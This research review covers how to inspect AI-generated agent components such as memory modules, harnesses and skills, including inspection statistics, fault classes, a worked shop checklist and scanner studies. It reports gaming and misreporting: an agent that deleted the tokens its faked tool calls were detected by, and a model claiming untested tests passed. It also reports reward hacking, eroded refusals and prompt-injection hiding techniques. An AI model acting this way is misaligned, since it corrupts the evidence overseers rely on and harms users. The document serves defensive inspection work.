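# Inspecting automatically learned agent components with AI and human review

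## What learned agent components are and how they have been inspected so far

An AI agent, or agentic system, is a language model together with the code, tools, memory and instructions that let it carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program or finding an object in a simulated house. Until recently, people wrote everything except the model by hand. Some researchers now have another AI system write these parts. One model writes a candidate part, a program measures how well the agent does with it, and the version with the best score is kept. The result is a learned component, which no person designed and possibly no person has read.

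Inspection means examining a learned component, before or during its use, to accept, reject, repair or escalate it (pass it from an automatic check or an AI reviewer to a person). The researchers who build these systems have mostly run the components in a sandbox, which isolates code from the rest of the computer, and read the code by hand. Nobody has yet tested a complete inspection process for learned components. Much of the evidence on how one might work comes from related practices, mainly code review and scanning agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for one kind of task.

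### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that lasts must be stored in the software around it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. The scaffold has four parts: the prompts, the memory with its rules for storing and retrieving, the tools, and the control logic, including scheduling and safety constraints.

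The harness strongly affects what the agent does. It assembles the history that the model sees, limits the number of turns, runs commands, and checks the work before the agent may stop. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) brings together evaluations showing that when the same model runs inside different production harnesses, its typical failures depend on the harness design and not the model family. For the purposes of inspection, learned components are pieces of Σ. The model's weights are also learned, but through training, and examining them is a different problem.

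### One turn of the search loop

*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) presents ALMA, a system that replaces an agent's hand-made memory with one found by search. A meta agent running on GPT-5 writes memory code for a second agent, which runs on the smaller GPT-5-nano and plays four text-based games: household tasks (ALFWorld), treasure hunts and cooking (TextWorld), a puzzle game with movable rules (Baba Is AI) and a dungeon game (MiniHack). Only the second agent's memory changes during the search.

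Each design must provide two functions. After a task, the agent calls `general_update`, which takes the task log and stores what seems worth keeping. Before the next task, it calls `general_retrieve`, whose output goes directly into the agent's prompt. The meta agent can implement these functions with any Python code, including databases, graphs and further calls to language models.

The search keeps an archive of every design so far, with its code, its score, a sample of its logs and a count of how often the search has drawn on it. A step begins by sampling up to five designs from this archive. For design *i*, with success rate *f*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ earlier draws, the sampling score is

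*J*ᵢ = σ(*f*ᵢ − *f*₀) − α log(1 + *t*ᵢ)

Here *f*₀ is the agent's success rate without any memory, σ is an S-shaped function that maps the difference to the range from 0 to 1, and α, set to 0.5, penalizes designs that have already had many turns. Another formula converts the scores into probabilities, none of which is zero, so a mediocre design can become an ancestor of the winner. Xiong and colleagues consider this a strength, and on ALFWorld their search beat a greedy one that always built on the current leader. For an inspector it is also a drawback, because a flawed design that nobody would deploy can still pass its code on to later designs.

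The meta agent then reviews the source code, score and logs of each sampled design, labels the retrieved memories as useful or confusing, and proposes a prioritized list of changes. It rewrites the code based on that list. The new program first runs on five tasks, and if it crashes, the meta agent receives the error and can try up to three times to fix it. In the full evaluation, the agent plays half of the learning tasks without memory, and the logs of those games fill the new database. It plays the other half three times with memory on, and the design's score is the average success rate across those games. The code, score and sample logs are added to the archive, and the next step starts.

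Eleven steps produced 43 designs. With the stronger GPT-5-mini in the playing agent, the best learned designs reached an average success rate of 53.9 percent over the four games, compared with 48.6 percent for the best hand-made design and 41.1 percent without memory. On Baba Is AI, however, a hand-made design had a higher success rate than the learned ones.

This loop checks whether the code crashes and how the agent scores, but does not otherwise examine what the code does. The published pseudocode includes no human review at any point from the first sample to the final selection.

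### From Eurisko to self-improving harnesses

The ambition is much older than language models. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO generated and modified its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues recount that its practical success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. By contrast, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change raised its expected reward. Such a proof would be a perfect inspection of each change with respect to that one goal, but nobody can produce these proofs for realistic systems.

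Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, gave the modern field its name and vocabulary. A search space determines which agents the system can express, a search algorithm explores that space, and an evaluation function scores the agents it finds. In their method, Meta Agent Search, a meta agent running on GPT-4 wrote new agents over 25 or 30 rounds, each as a single Python function inside a framework of under 100 lines. The best agent it found for a set of multilingual math problems solved 53.4 percent of them, compared with 39.0 percent for the best hand-designed agent. Hu and colleagues note that an evaluation function could also score cost or safety, but their experiments scored only performance.

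The next step was to drop the separate meta agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. It starts with tools for running shell commands and editing files. A parent agent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature, and builds it into a copy of itself. This child then attempts 10 coding tasks, 50 more if it passes, and 200 in all if it appears to be among the best. Only children that compile and can still edit a codebase enter the archive from which parents are chosen. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent. Benchmark results thus replaced Schmidhuber's proof as the test of a change. The agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

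By late 2026 the same idea had reached the full runtime software of working agents. Shah and Kathrotia describe a cycle of diagnosing failures, then proposing, validating and deploying patches, in which an accepted patch can go directly into the default harness for later runs. Their comparison of current systems gives the validation method for each of its sixteen entries, and none lists a human reader. Some systems require that scores on held-out tasks not fall, some confirm that the new code runs, and one uses a language model as a critic to reject rules that fit only particular tasks.

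### What the builders say they checked

The three research papers that led up to this point do describe safeguards, each in a paragraph or two.

| | Containment | Reading by people | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Containers for all generated code; warnings to users in the codebase | "Thorough manual inspections" for harmful behavior | Archive of agents with their scores |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sandboxes; a strict time limit on each run; limited network access; edits only to the agent's own Python code | Monitoring of performance and code changes | Full lineage of changes and evaluations, which permits rollback |
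| Xiong and colleagues | Sandboxes for validating and running each design | "Human oversight" for harmful actions such as prompt injection | Archive of code, scores and sample logs |

Hu and colleagues describe their containment concretely enough for another laboratory to copy, but not their reading of the agents. They do not say how many agents they read, who read them, what would have counted as harmful, or whether anyone found anything. They thought overtly malicious code highly unlikely with the models of the time and worried more about code that does damage because the model is incompetent or poorly aligned, but they did not turn either concern into a list of things to look for.

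Zhang and colleagues say more about their records. Their archive preserves each agent's lineage, the chain of earlier agents it descends from, so a reviewer can trace a fault to the change that introduced it and go back to an earlier version. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior, although a side experiment produced a case of objective hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. They don't say who reviewed the code changes, how often, or whether they ever rejected a change as a result.

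The only harm Xiong and colleagues name for ALMA is prompt injection, text that inserts unauthorized instructions into a model's input. This is a sensible worry for a component whose output goes directly into a prompt. They do not say whether a person read all 43 designs from a search or only the winner, or whether the reading came before or after the code had run. They acknowledge that this arrangement will not last. They write that as such systems grow and enter use, it will be "essential to establish a systematic inspection mechanism", which may include both AI and human inspection. They leave to future research what the mechanism would look for and how AI and human inspectors would divide the work.

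Nobody recorded how well the existing inspection method worked, so anyone who proposes a better one has no baseline to compare it with. The omission is understandable, because these were laboratory experiments, and Zhang and colleagues state that they deployed none of the agents they discovered.

### Readable code and understood code

All three searches write their designs as code. Hu and colleagues present this as a safety advantage because people can often read a program, which makes it easier to debug. Code has names and comments, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. An inspector can compare two versions of the code line by line, remove one function and run the rest, or search for every place where the program opens a network connection. Ren and colleagues point out that changes to the scaffold are also typically easier to undo than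 changes to the weights.

People can read a program without fully understanding it. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could lead to increasingly complex and uninterpretable logic, and ALMA already provides a small, harmless example. Xiong and colleagues print the code of their best MiniHack design with a sample of its output. The code is tidy, with five layers, descriptive function names and plenty of comments. In the sample output, one list shows walls in six of the eight directions, but another shows that the agent can move in all eight. The first three moves the design suggests are east, north and northeast, all of which are on the list of walls.

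The likely cause is a helper function that scans the game's description for lines about walls and records each direction but not the distance. It therefore records a wall far to the east the same way as an adjacent one, and a later function turns the list into a tip to avoid those "blocked" directions. In a similar inconsistency, one function treats the hash sign on the map as open corridor and another treats it as a wall. Each function makes sense by itself, and a reader can see the conflict only by following the data from one to the next. This design scored highest in its search, so selection by score had not removed the faults.

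The same design also calls a language model at five points, for example to summarize a finished game, draw lessons from old games, or outline a plan. An inspector reading the code can see the instructions sent to the model but not its output, which does not exist yet. That output can end up in the agent's prompt, sometimes after being stored in the database.

Production harnesses are harder to inspect because they run to tens of thousands of lines and their parts rely on shared assumptions. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of a new output filter that removes the error trace a new verification step needs. A reviewer could reasonably approve either change on its own.

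### Inspection, testing and the numbers that describe an inspector

Performance testing runs a component on tasks and records a score. Runtime monitoring tracks what the component does once it is in use. Inspection examines the component itself, including its code, prompts and behavior when probed, and ends in a decision about whether to use it.

Suppose a memory design copies text from old logs into the agent's prompt without filtering it. It may score very well on a benchmark whose logs contain no hostile text. It would also pass the kind of acceptance gate that Shah and Kathrotia formalize, which requires that the modified code run and that results on held-out tasks not get worse. A runtime monitor might catch the first attack, but someone who reads the code can see beforehand that hostile text could reach the prompt, if they think to trace where the log text goes.

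A few statistical terms describe how good an inspector is. Suppose 10 of 200 learned designs contain a fault. The base rate, the share of faulty designs before any inspection, is 5 percent. A reviewer flags 27 designs, 8 of which are faulty. The reviewer's recall, the share of faults found, is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent, and the miss rate is the remaining 20 percent. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 8 out of 27, or about 30 percent. The other 19 flags are false alarms, so the reviewer wrongly flagged 10 percent of the 190 sound designs.

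Precision depends on the base rate even if the reviewer never changes. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If only 1 percent of designs are faulty, the same reviewer's precision falls to about 7 percent, and a person must check about thirteen flags for each real fault. Rare faults therefore take a lot of work to find, even when the reviewer misses few of them.

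None of the three research groups reports the recall of its manual reading (the share of actual faults it catches), so a clean result is only limited evidence that there are no faults. Suppose that 3 of the 80 agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine's run had contained a hidden fault, and that a reader had a 30 percent chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The reader would have had a 0.7³, or about 34 percent, chance of missing all three and reporting no evidence of a problem.

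## What an inspector has to look for

An inspector can build a checklist from faults that researchers have already found in learned components. The best documented fault is a case of objective hacking in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for which Zhang and colleagues published the scoring rule, the detection method and the exact lines of code the agent changed.

### An agent that disabled its own detector

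Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside these agents, sometimes faked tool use when its input grew very long, by writing a tool call and a result as ordinary text without calling any tool. In one log it reported that six tests of Django, a web framework, had all passed, although it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues ran the search on this problem for 150 rounds.

Each agent's score was its average over three coding tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. On each task, an agent earned up to one point for a log free of faked tool use. An agent with a clean log could earn a second point if every call to the model used a tool.

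The agent's code was made to write special tokens into its record whenever a tool really ran, so that faked tool calls could be found automatically. A model that imitated the record would copy the tokens too, so any tokens in the model's own text pointed to a faked call. The agents could not see the functions that searched for the tokens.

Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output if the tool had not run. Agent 114 reached 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the special tokens, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, but the model still faked tool calls. A search that kept only the top score would have chosen agent 114 over agent 96.

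The change removes special tokens that a separate program searches for, but it looks like a harmless cleanup. It replaces three entries containing those tokens with a single record that has fields for the tool's name, input and result, along with a comment that the code now uses a structured format. A reviewer could easily approve this without knowing about the other program. Knowing about it would let a reviewer catch the problem in seconds, or have a script reject any change to those lines.

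Zhang and colleagues also found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions. They give no rates or explanation. The likely reason is that agents could see exactly which text to avoid, and avoiding it takes less work than fixing the model. Hiding the functions was not enough, because the detector relied on tokens written by the agent's own code, which agent 114 could still see and edit.

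### High scores for the wrong reason

The same thing has happened in newer searches. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search over agent harnesses that reported a perfect result on 30 programming tasks, with every task working and every attack blocked. The original harness had a combined score of 46.7 out of 100 on the same tasks. But the winning harness's logs showed that the code it produced was not secure. When the researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for comparison, it repeatedly produced agents with the search tasks' crash pattern written directly into their code, a milder fault that helps only on those tasks.

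An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) measured how often this happens when agents optimize code. It compared the score the agent could see with results on tasks it could not see. The visible score improved but the hidden results did not in 73.8 percent of optimizations of graphics-chip programs and 46.8 percent of optimizations of other algorithms. These were ordinary programs, not parts of agents, so the percentages may not apply to learned components.

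Some of these tricks are hard to predict. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on people who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs through repeated AI rewriting. One user said that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its "length". Before each search, an AI critic compared the user's setup with a list of known loopholes. The critic caught many common loopholes, but new hacks still often appeared during the search.

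Objective hacking is not inevitable. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the rate of hacking fell along the line of agents that the search discovered, as measured on 38 combinations of programs and contexts not used for selection. The researchers had designed the search to keep the signal guiding each agent's work separate from the one used to select agents. They could not tell which code changes had caused the drop.

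### Four ways for self-improvement to go wrong

The agents in these cases were optimizing a score during a search, but an agent can also change for the worse while it learns from its everyday work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term misevolution for self-improvement that leads to unwanted or harmful behavior, which can happen without an attacker. The paper tests four parts of an agent that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow.

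For the model, they compared each system's safety scores before and after training on tasks the system had generated for itself. The scores fell in every model they tested. After training, one agent that operates a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites. A person who reads only the harness code would not see this change, because it is in the model's weights.

The memory experiment used a coding agent that stores strategies from past work. Shao and colleagues let it learn from three rounds of ordinary software tasks and then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 percent before the learning to 54.4 percent afterwards, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the other quarter of cases after the learning, the agent neither refused nor produced a successful attack.

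They also gave seven leading models remembered cases from sales, customer service, medicine or finance, followed by a new request. The memories showed which actions had earned good feedback. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated these actions more than 60 percent of the time, even when doing so harmed the user or the business. One agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. A service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for. Without the memories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer.

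The refund habit can appear suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The memory code had not changed, so rereading it at round 60 would not have revealed the problem.

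Shao and colleagues tested tools by giving each of eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to build a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive with a file path designed to overwrite part of the system. Across the models, 56 to 76 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely, with an average of 65.5 percent. In about half of these failures (34.5 percentage points), the tool was insecure. In the rest (31 points), the tool was secure, but the agent used it without a necessary check. An inspector who looked only at the tools would have missed the failures with secure tools.

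The agents did worse with outside tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects to make 371 samples, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Of six models, the one that refused most often did so only 7.28 percent of the time. When explicitly told to judge the project's safety first, that model refused 69 percent of the time.

The workflow experiment began with an agent that answered coding questions in a single step. After 20 rounds of optimization, the best workflow made three separate attempts and used another step to choose among them. Although nothing in this design looks dangerous, refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. The selection step tended to choose detailed answers. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server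 instead of one that only printed a simulated message.

### Later measurements and possible causes

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests with 11 newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in the memory test. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of unsafe answers among the other ten.

| Domain | Without memories | With memories |
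|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% |

The test had only 40 cases across the four domains, so a single case can move a domain's result by ten points. In sales, most models already gave many unsafe answers without memories. The effect in customer service is much too large to be due to chance in such a small sample.

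Newer models handled their own tools somewhat better, with 24 to 56 percent of the risky tasks ending unsafely, depending on the model. But they still accepted 82 to 95 percent of the malicious projects.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding safety reminders to the prompts, but the results were very uneven. A reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95 to under 3 percent, but made no real difference to Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller open model. In the memory test, a reminder lowered GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 100 percent to zero in sales, but left it at 100 percent in customer service. An inspector who finds a safety reminder in a component's code still has to test whether it works.

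Memories can make an agent less safe even when they come from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience from harmless web and household tasks and then gave them harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests with the memories than without them. On a set of harmful browser tasks, the share that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37 to 51 percent.

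Longer prompts can also change a model's behavior, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38 percent, close to where it started, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase. They attribute this to the memories containing many examples of completing tasks and few of declining one. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

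Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect result in the test by Liu and colleagues but did worse with memories in this study, from 17 to 22 percent on the browser tasks, so a perfect result on one memory test does not rule out a problem on another.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures as skills. In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer works with a code repository. The hook sends local settings files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard hooks. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a hook that leaks that person's settings file.

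Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods, all with the same underlying model. Each combination worked through a mix of harmful and harmless tasks, then received three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. An AI judge rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer. Average ratings per combination ranged from 3 to 4.2 out of 5, so many of these steps would probably not stand out to someone skimming the skill.

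When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent. Harmless experience rarely taught agents a harmful procedure that they would then use on a harmless request. This is consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who measured a different effect and found that harmless experience made agents more willing to carry out a harmful request. An inspector has to test for both effects.

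Self-modification can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents read and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and edit the file that holds their core instructions. They gave one agent's edited file to four models and tried 30 prompt injection attacks. The attacks succeeded less often against all four, and for one model the success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. Many popular posts on the network were about security, which probably explains the improvement. Agents that read something else might have changed in another direction.

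### Six classes of fault

These faults fall into six classes. A fault can belong to several, and each class that applies is worth recording because the repairs differ.

Some components raise their score without doing what the metric is meant to measure. The service agent raised its ratings by giving away money, and the winning harness in *Harmony Harness* passed a security test with insecure code. A good way to find such faults is to compare the score with a second measure that the search never used. If only the score improved, someone should find out why.

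Excessive permissions or data flows allow a component to read, change or send more than its job requires. The Git hook is an example, and security scanners find similar flaws in published agent skills. Shao and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an agent built a tool to remove personal details from customer data. The tool removed a fixed list of details, such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

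Instructions hidden in stored text are part of the data a component handles, so the component's code can look clean. For their prompt injection tests, Liu and colleagues hid commands in web pages as comments, in nearly transparent one-pixel letters and in hidden form fields. A person looking at the page sees nothing unusual, but an agent that reads the page's source receives the command. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store a text from permission for that text to influence a later action. For example, an agent may need to keep a customer's complaint in memory, but it should not treat sentences in the complaint as orders.

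Interference with evaluation or logging damages the evidence that an inspector relies on. Agent 114 belongs to both this class and the first. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such interference is worse in a self-improving agent than in a single task, because later versions inherit the altered code and the damage can build up. The paper therefore audits each change to the harness.

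Experimenters can make tampering harder from the start. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the AI that rewrites a harness can read the expected answers and scores on the validation tasks because it needs them to diagnose failures, but it can write only to the harness and its own workspace. The final evaluation starts after the harness is frozen, and the experimenters keep a record of every tool call and every version for inspection. These measures limit the damage, but an inspector still has to check whether any validation answers ended up in the harness.

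Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A secure unpacking tool can overwrite system files when the agent using it skips a check. Three ordinary attempts followed by an ordinary selection step produced more harmful code than one attempt. Mao and colleagues built nine of their 25 test sequences around this problem. In these, the agent learns a chain that collects data, processes it and sends it somewhere. A later task needs only the local steps, but the agent may run the whole chain. An inspector therefore has to know what else the agent can do, including with tools not mentioned in the component.

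Loss of safeguards means the agent no longer refuses or double-checks things it used to. The coding agent whose refusals fell to 54.4 percent had this fault, and so did the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested. There may be no bad line of code and no hostile sentence in the memory, so the only way to find the fault is to compare how the agent handles the same requests with and without the component.

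Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 683 papers, list the properties that stored information can lose as an agent reuses it: provenance, authority, scope, privacy, integrity and recoverability. Most of these correspond to one or more of the six classes, but recoverability, the owners' ability to undo a bad change, does not. Provenance also deserves its own checklist item, because nobody can fully remove a bad memory without knowing where it came from and what else it has affected.

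### A worked checklist

In this invented example, an online shop has a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. A meta agent wrote its memory module, using the same two functions as the designs by Xiong and colleagues. The search chose this module because it produced the highest average customer rating in simulated conversations. The code is simplified.

```python
def general_update(log):
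    # keep the record short
    log.steps = [s for s in log.steps if not s.failed]
    customer = orders_db.lookup(log.customer_id)
    cases.save(log.text(), customer, log.rating)
    if log.rating >= 4:
        rules.save(model("What earned this rating? Write a rule.",
                         log.text()))

def general_retrieve(task):
    best = cases.search(task.text, top=3, sort_by="rating")
    return rules.all() + best
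```

After each conversation, the module removes failed steps from the log, looks up the customer's order record, and saves the trimmed log and the record with the rating. If the rating is at least 4, a language model writes a general rule about what went well. Before the next conversation, the module puts all the rules and three similar, highly rated cases into the agent's prompt.

An inspector can settle some questions by reading the code, but others require running it. A few depend on what the organization wants the agent to do. The inspector doesn't have to work out what the meta agent was trying to achieve. For agent 114, it was enough to know that Zhang and colleagues wanted the tokens left unchanged.

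| Question | Class of fault | Settled by | Result or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data can the module reach? | Permissions and data flows | Code | Past conversations, saved rules and order records |
| Does it need all of this? | Permissions and data flows | Intent | Probably not: advice on handling complaints should not require order records |
| Can one customer's details reach another's conversation? | Permissions and data flows | Code | Yes: the search covers all customers, and the order record is part of each case |
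| Can a customer's words enter later prompts? | Hidden instructions | Code | Yes, directly in a saved case or indirectly through a rule |
| Can the owners trace a rule to its source? | Hidden instructions | Code | No: the module saves the rule without a link to the conversation |
| Will the agent obey a planted command? | Hidden instructions | Run | Put a command in a highly rated conversation and watch later ones |
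| Does the module alter the evaluator's evidence? | Interference with logging | Code, then run | It overwrites the steps in the log; compare the evaluator's copy before and after |
| Do the rules serve the shop or only the rating? | Function differs from metric | Run, then intent | Generate rules from sample conversations and have someone who knows the refund policy read them |
| Does the memory lead to improper refunds? | Safe parts, unsafe together | Run | Replay the same requests with and without memory and count the refunds outside the policy |
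| Does the agent still refuse what it should? | Loss of safeguards | Run | Send harmful requests with no memory, with a full memory and with neutral text of the same length |

An inspector can send this module back for repair after reading only the code. The module should search only conversations it is allowed to share, leave out the order records, link each rule to its source and work on a copy of the log. The line that removes failed steps shows why intent in the narrow sense matters so little. Its comment gives a reasonable purpose, which may well be sincere, but if the evaluator uses the same log, the failures still disappear from the evaluator's evidence.

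The repaired module could still teach the agent to give unnecessary refunds. The code prompts a language model to identify what earned a high rating, and "offer a refund early" may be a correct answer. No line of code is faulty, so a scanner would have nothing to flag. A careful reader might suspect the problem from the prompt's wording, but would have to run the module to see which rules it produces. Someone would then have to decide whether each rule agrees with what the shop wants.

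For these runs, the inspector has to fill the memory with ordinary conversations, hostile text and a few cases where bad behavior earned a high rating. With an empty database, the module would have no rules or old cases to add to the prompt, and most of the tests would find nothing. The simulated service agent in the study by Shao and colleagues was stable until one unreasonable refund earned a good rating, so a test that stopped after 50 rounds would have missed the fault.

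## Automatic checks: sandboxes, scanners, tests and proofs

A program can answer some questions about the shop's memory module without anyone reading the code. It can block the module's access to the order records, trace a customer's words into a later prompt, or compare the conversation log before and after an update. Such checks use so few resources that the owners of a search can run them on every design.

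Most experience with such checks comes from agent skills, of which online marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands. People wrote many of these skills, some to steal data, whereas a meta agent produces learned components while working toward a score. Skills and learned components probably have different faults, so a check's error rate on skills is only a rough guide to its error rate on learned components.

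### Restricted interfaces and permissions

A new component must fit the agent's interface before it can run. ALMA's memory designs must provide `general_update` and `general_retrieve`, and a script can reject a design that lacks either one. The interface fixes how the agent calls the memory, but the two functions can contain any Python code.

Permissions limit what the code can do. The owners list the allowed operations, such as reading and writing one database. The runtime checks each attempted operation against the list, allows or refuses it, and records the attempt. If the shop's runtime refused access to the order records, it would prevent one fault on the checklist without any analysis of the code.

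Many skills come with a list of the tools they supposedly need, but Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scan Before You Install* that the runtime's settings determine what a skill can do, whatever its author declared. Their scanner compares the declaration with the operations it finds in the code and reports a mismatch if, for example, a skill that declares only file access also uses the network. This comparison found no mismatches in 1,587 skills from popular code repositories, but that may only be because few of them declared their capabilities, since the scanner skips the comparison when there is no declaration.

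Users also tend to approve a skill as a whole. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a skill advertised as a GIF maker could download and run ransomware. After one approval, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

A permission list cannot stop a component from misusing access it needs. A support agent has to be able to issue refunds, for example, and the runtime cannot distinguish a justified refund from one given to get a good rating. A search that can rewrite the whole harness can also rewrite its own restrictions, because the harness includes permission boundaries, sandboxes and validators (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Code as Agent Harness*). The owners can prevent this by keeping the enforcing code somewhere the search cannot edit.

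### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a component's files without running them. It lists each suspicious place and the rule it matched. The simplest scanners look for patterns in the text, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately.

More careful scanners follow data through the program. The one built by Gandhi and colleagues labels each value by its origin. Text from a public web page is harmless to disclose, but it should not determine a command, because the author of the page would then control the computer. If the program adds the page's text to a shell command, the combined text keeps the label and the scanner reports the command. The label also remains if the text passes through a function the scanner cannot analyze. If the program sends private data over the network, the scanner marks the case as unresolved, because the code alone does not show whether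 the recipient is authorized.

In a January 2026 study, Liu, Wang and colleagues ran a scanner called SkillScan on 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, and it flagged 26.1 percent of them. Two security researchers had separately labeled a sample of 200 of these skills by hand, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each, and judged 63 vulnerable. SkillScan found 52 of the 63 and raised 8 false alarms, for a recall of 82.5 percent and a precision of 86.7 percent.

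These figures include a language model's final verdict on every skill that the earlier stages flagged. The text patterns alone had a higher recall, 91.2 percent, but a precision of only 71.4 percent. So the model removed many false alarms but also dismissed some real faults.

Some of the 11 missed skills assembled a web address from pieces, so no pattern matched it. Others described a harmful action in harmless-sounding words or contained code that ran only under certain conditions. Half of the skills flagged by mistake were security tools, which need access to sensitive data to work.

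The share of flagged skills is not the share of vulnerable skills, because some flags are wrong and some faults have no flag. Multiplying by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds the missed faults:

0.261 × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 0.274

On this estimate, about 27 percent of the skills are vulnerable, and SkillScan missed roughly 1,500 of them. The calculation assumes that the hand labels are correct and that the precision and recall measured on 200 skills hold for all 31,132. The assumption about precision is doubtful, because precision rises with the share of skills that are vulnerable, and that share was higher in the labeled sample, at 31.5 percent. Assuming instead that the false-alarm rate holds (SkillScan flagged 8 of the 137 sound skills) gives about 26 percent. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the true figure is between 23 and 30 percent.

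"Vulnerable" is a broad term here. It covers deliberate theft, but also careless habits such as installing other software without fixing its version.

### Disagreement between scanners

Other scanners give very different figures. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected skills up to March 2026 and compared the results of seven scanning methods on two marketplaces, ClawHub and a larger one.

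| Scanner | Share flagged, ClawHub | Share flagged, larger marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | – |
| Classifier using GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |

The choice of scanner made more difference than the choice of marketplace. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. Together they flagged 8,402, but 6,032 of these were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five.

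Holzbauer and colleagues then tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious in the context of their software projects. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had rated high risk, and gave a language model excerpts from each project's documentation and code. A skill that reads passwords, for example, may be ordinary in a project for managing accounts, even if it looks alarming on its own. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52 percent) remained suspicious.

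The other 2,872 skills may still be unsafe, because the analysis looked for malicious projects, and an honest project can contain a dangerous skill. An attacker could also build a respectable project around a malicious skill. Two researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 available projects benign, but a sample of that size could easily miss a problem affecting 10 percent of projects. The results are compatible with SkillScan's 26 percent, because SkillScan also counted careless code.

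A learned component's context is the rest of the agent, and checking it can also reveal faults that can't be seen in the component alone. Agent 114's edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine had such a fault. The edit removed a few special tokens, which is not a dangerous operation, so a general scanner would not have flagged it.

Scanners sometimes disagree only about what to call a problem. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated the scanners' reports into a common list of mechanisms, such as code execution or misuse of permissions. For one skill, two scanners had flagged the same installation command, but one called it a supply-chain attack and the other called it data exfiltration.

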